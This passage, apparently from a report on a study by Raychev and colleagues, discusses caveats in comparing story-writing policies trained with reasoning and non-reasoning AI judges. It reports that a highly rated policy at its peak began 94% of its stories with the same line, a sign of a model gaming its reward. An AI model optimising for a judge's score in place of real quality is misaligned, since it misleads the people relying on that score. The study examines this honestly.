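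Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences could explain part of their result. They also note that the two groups of judges learned by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. They had another Qwen model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, and it preferred the story from the policy trained without reasoning in 42 pairs, barely more than half. Highly rated policies could also lack variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories that a policy wrote at its peak began with the same line.
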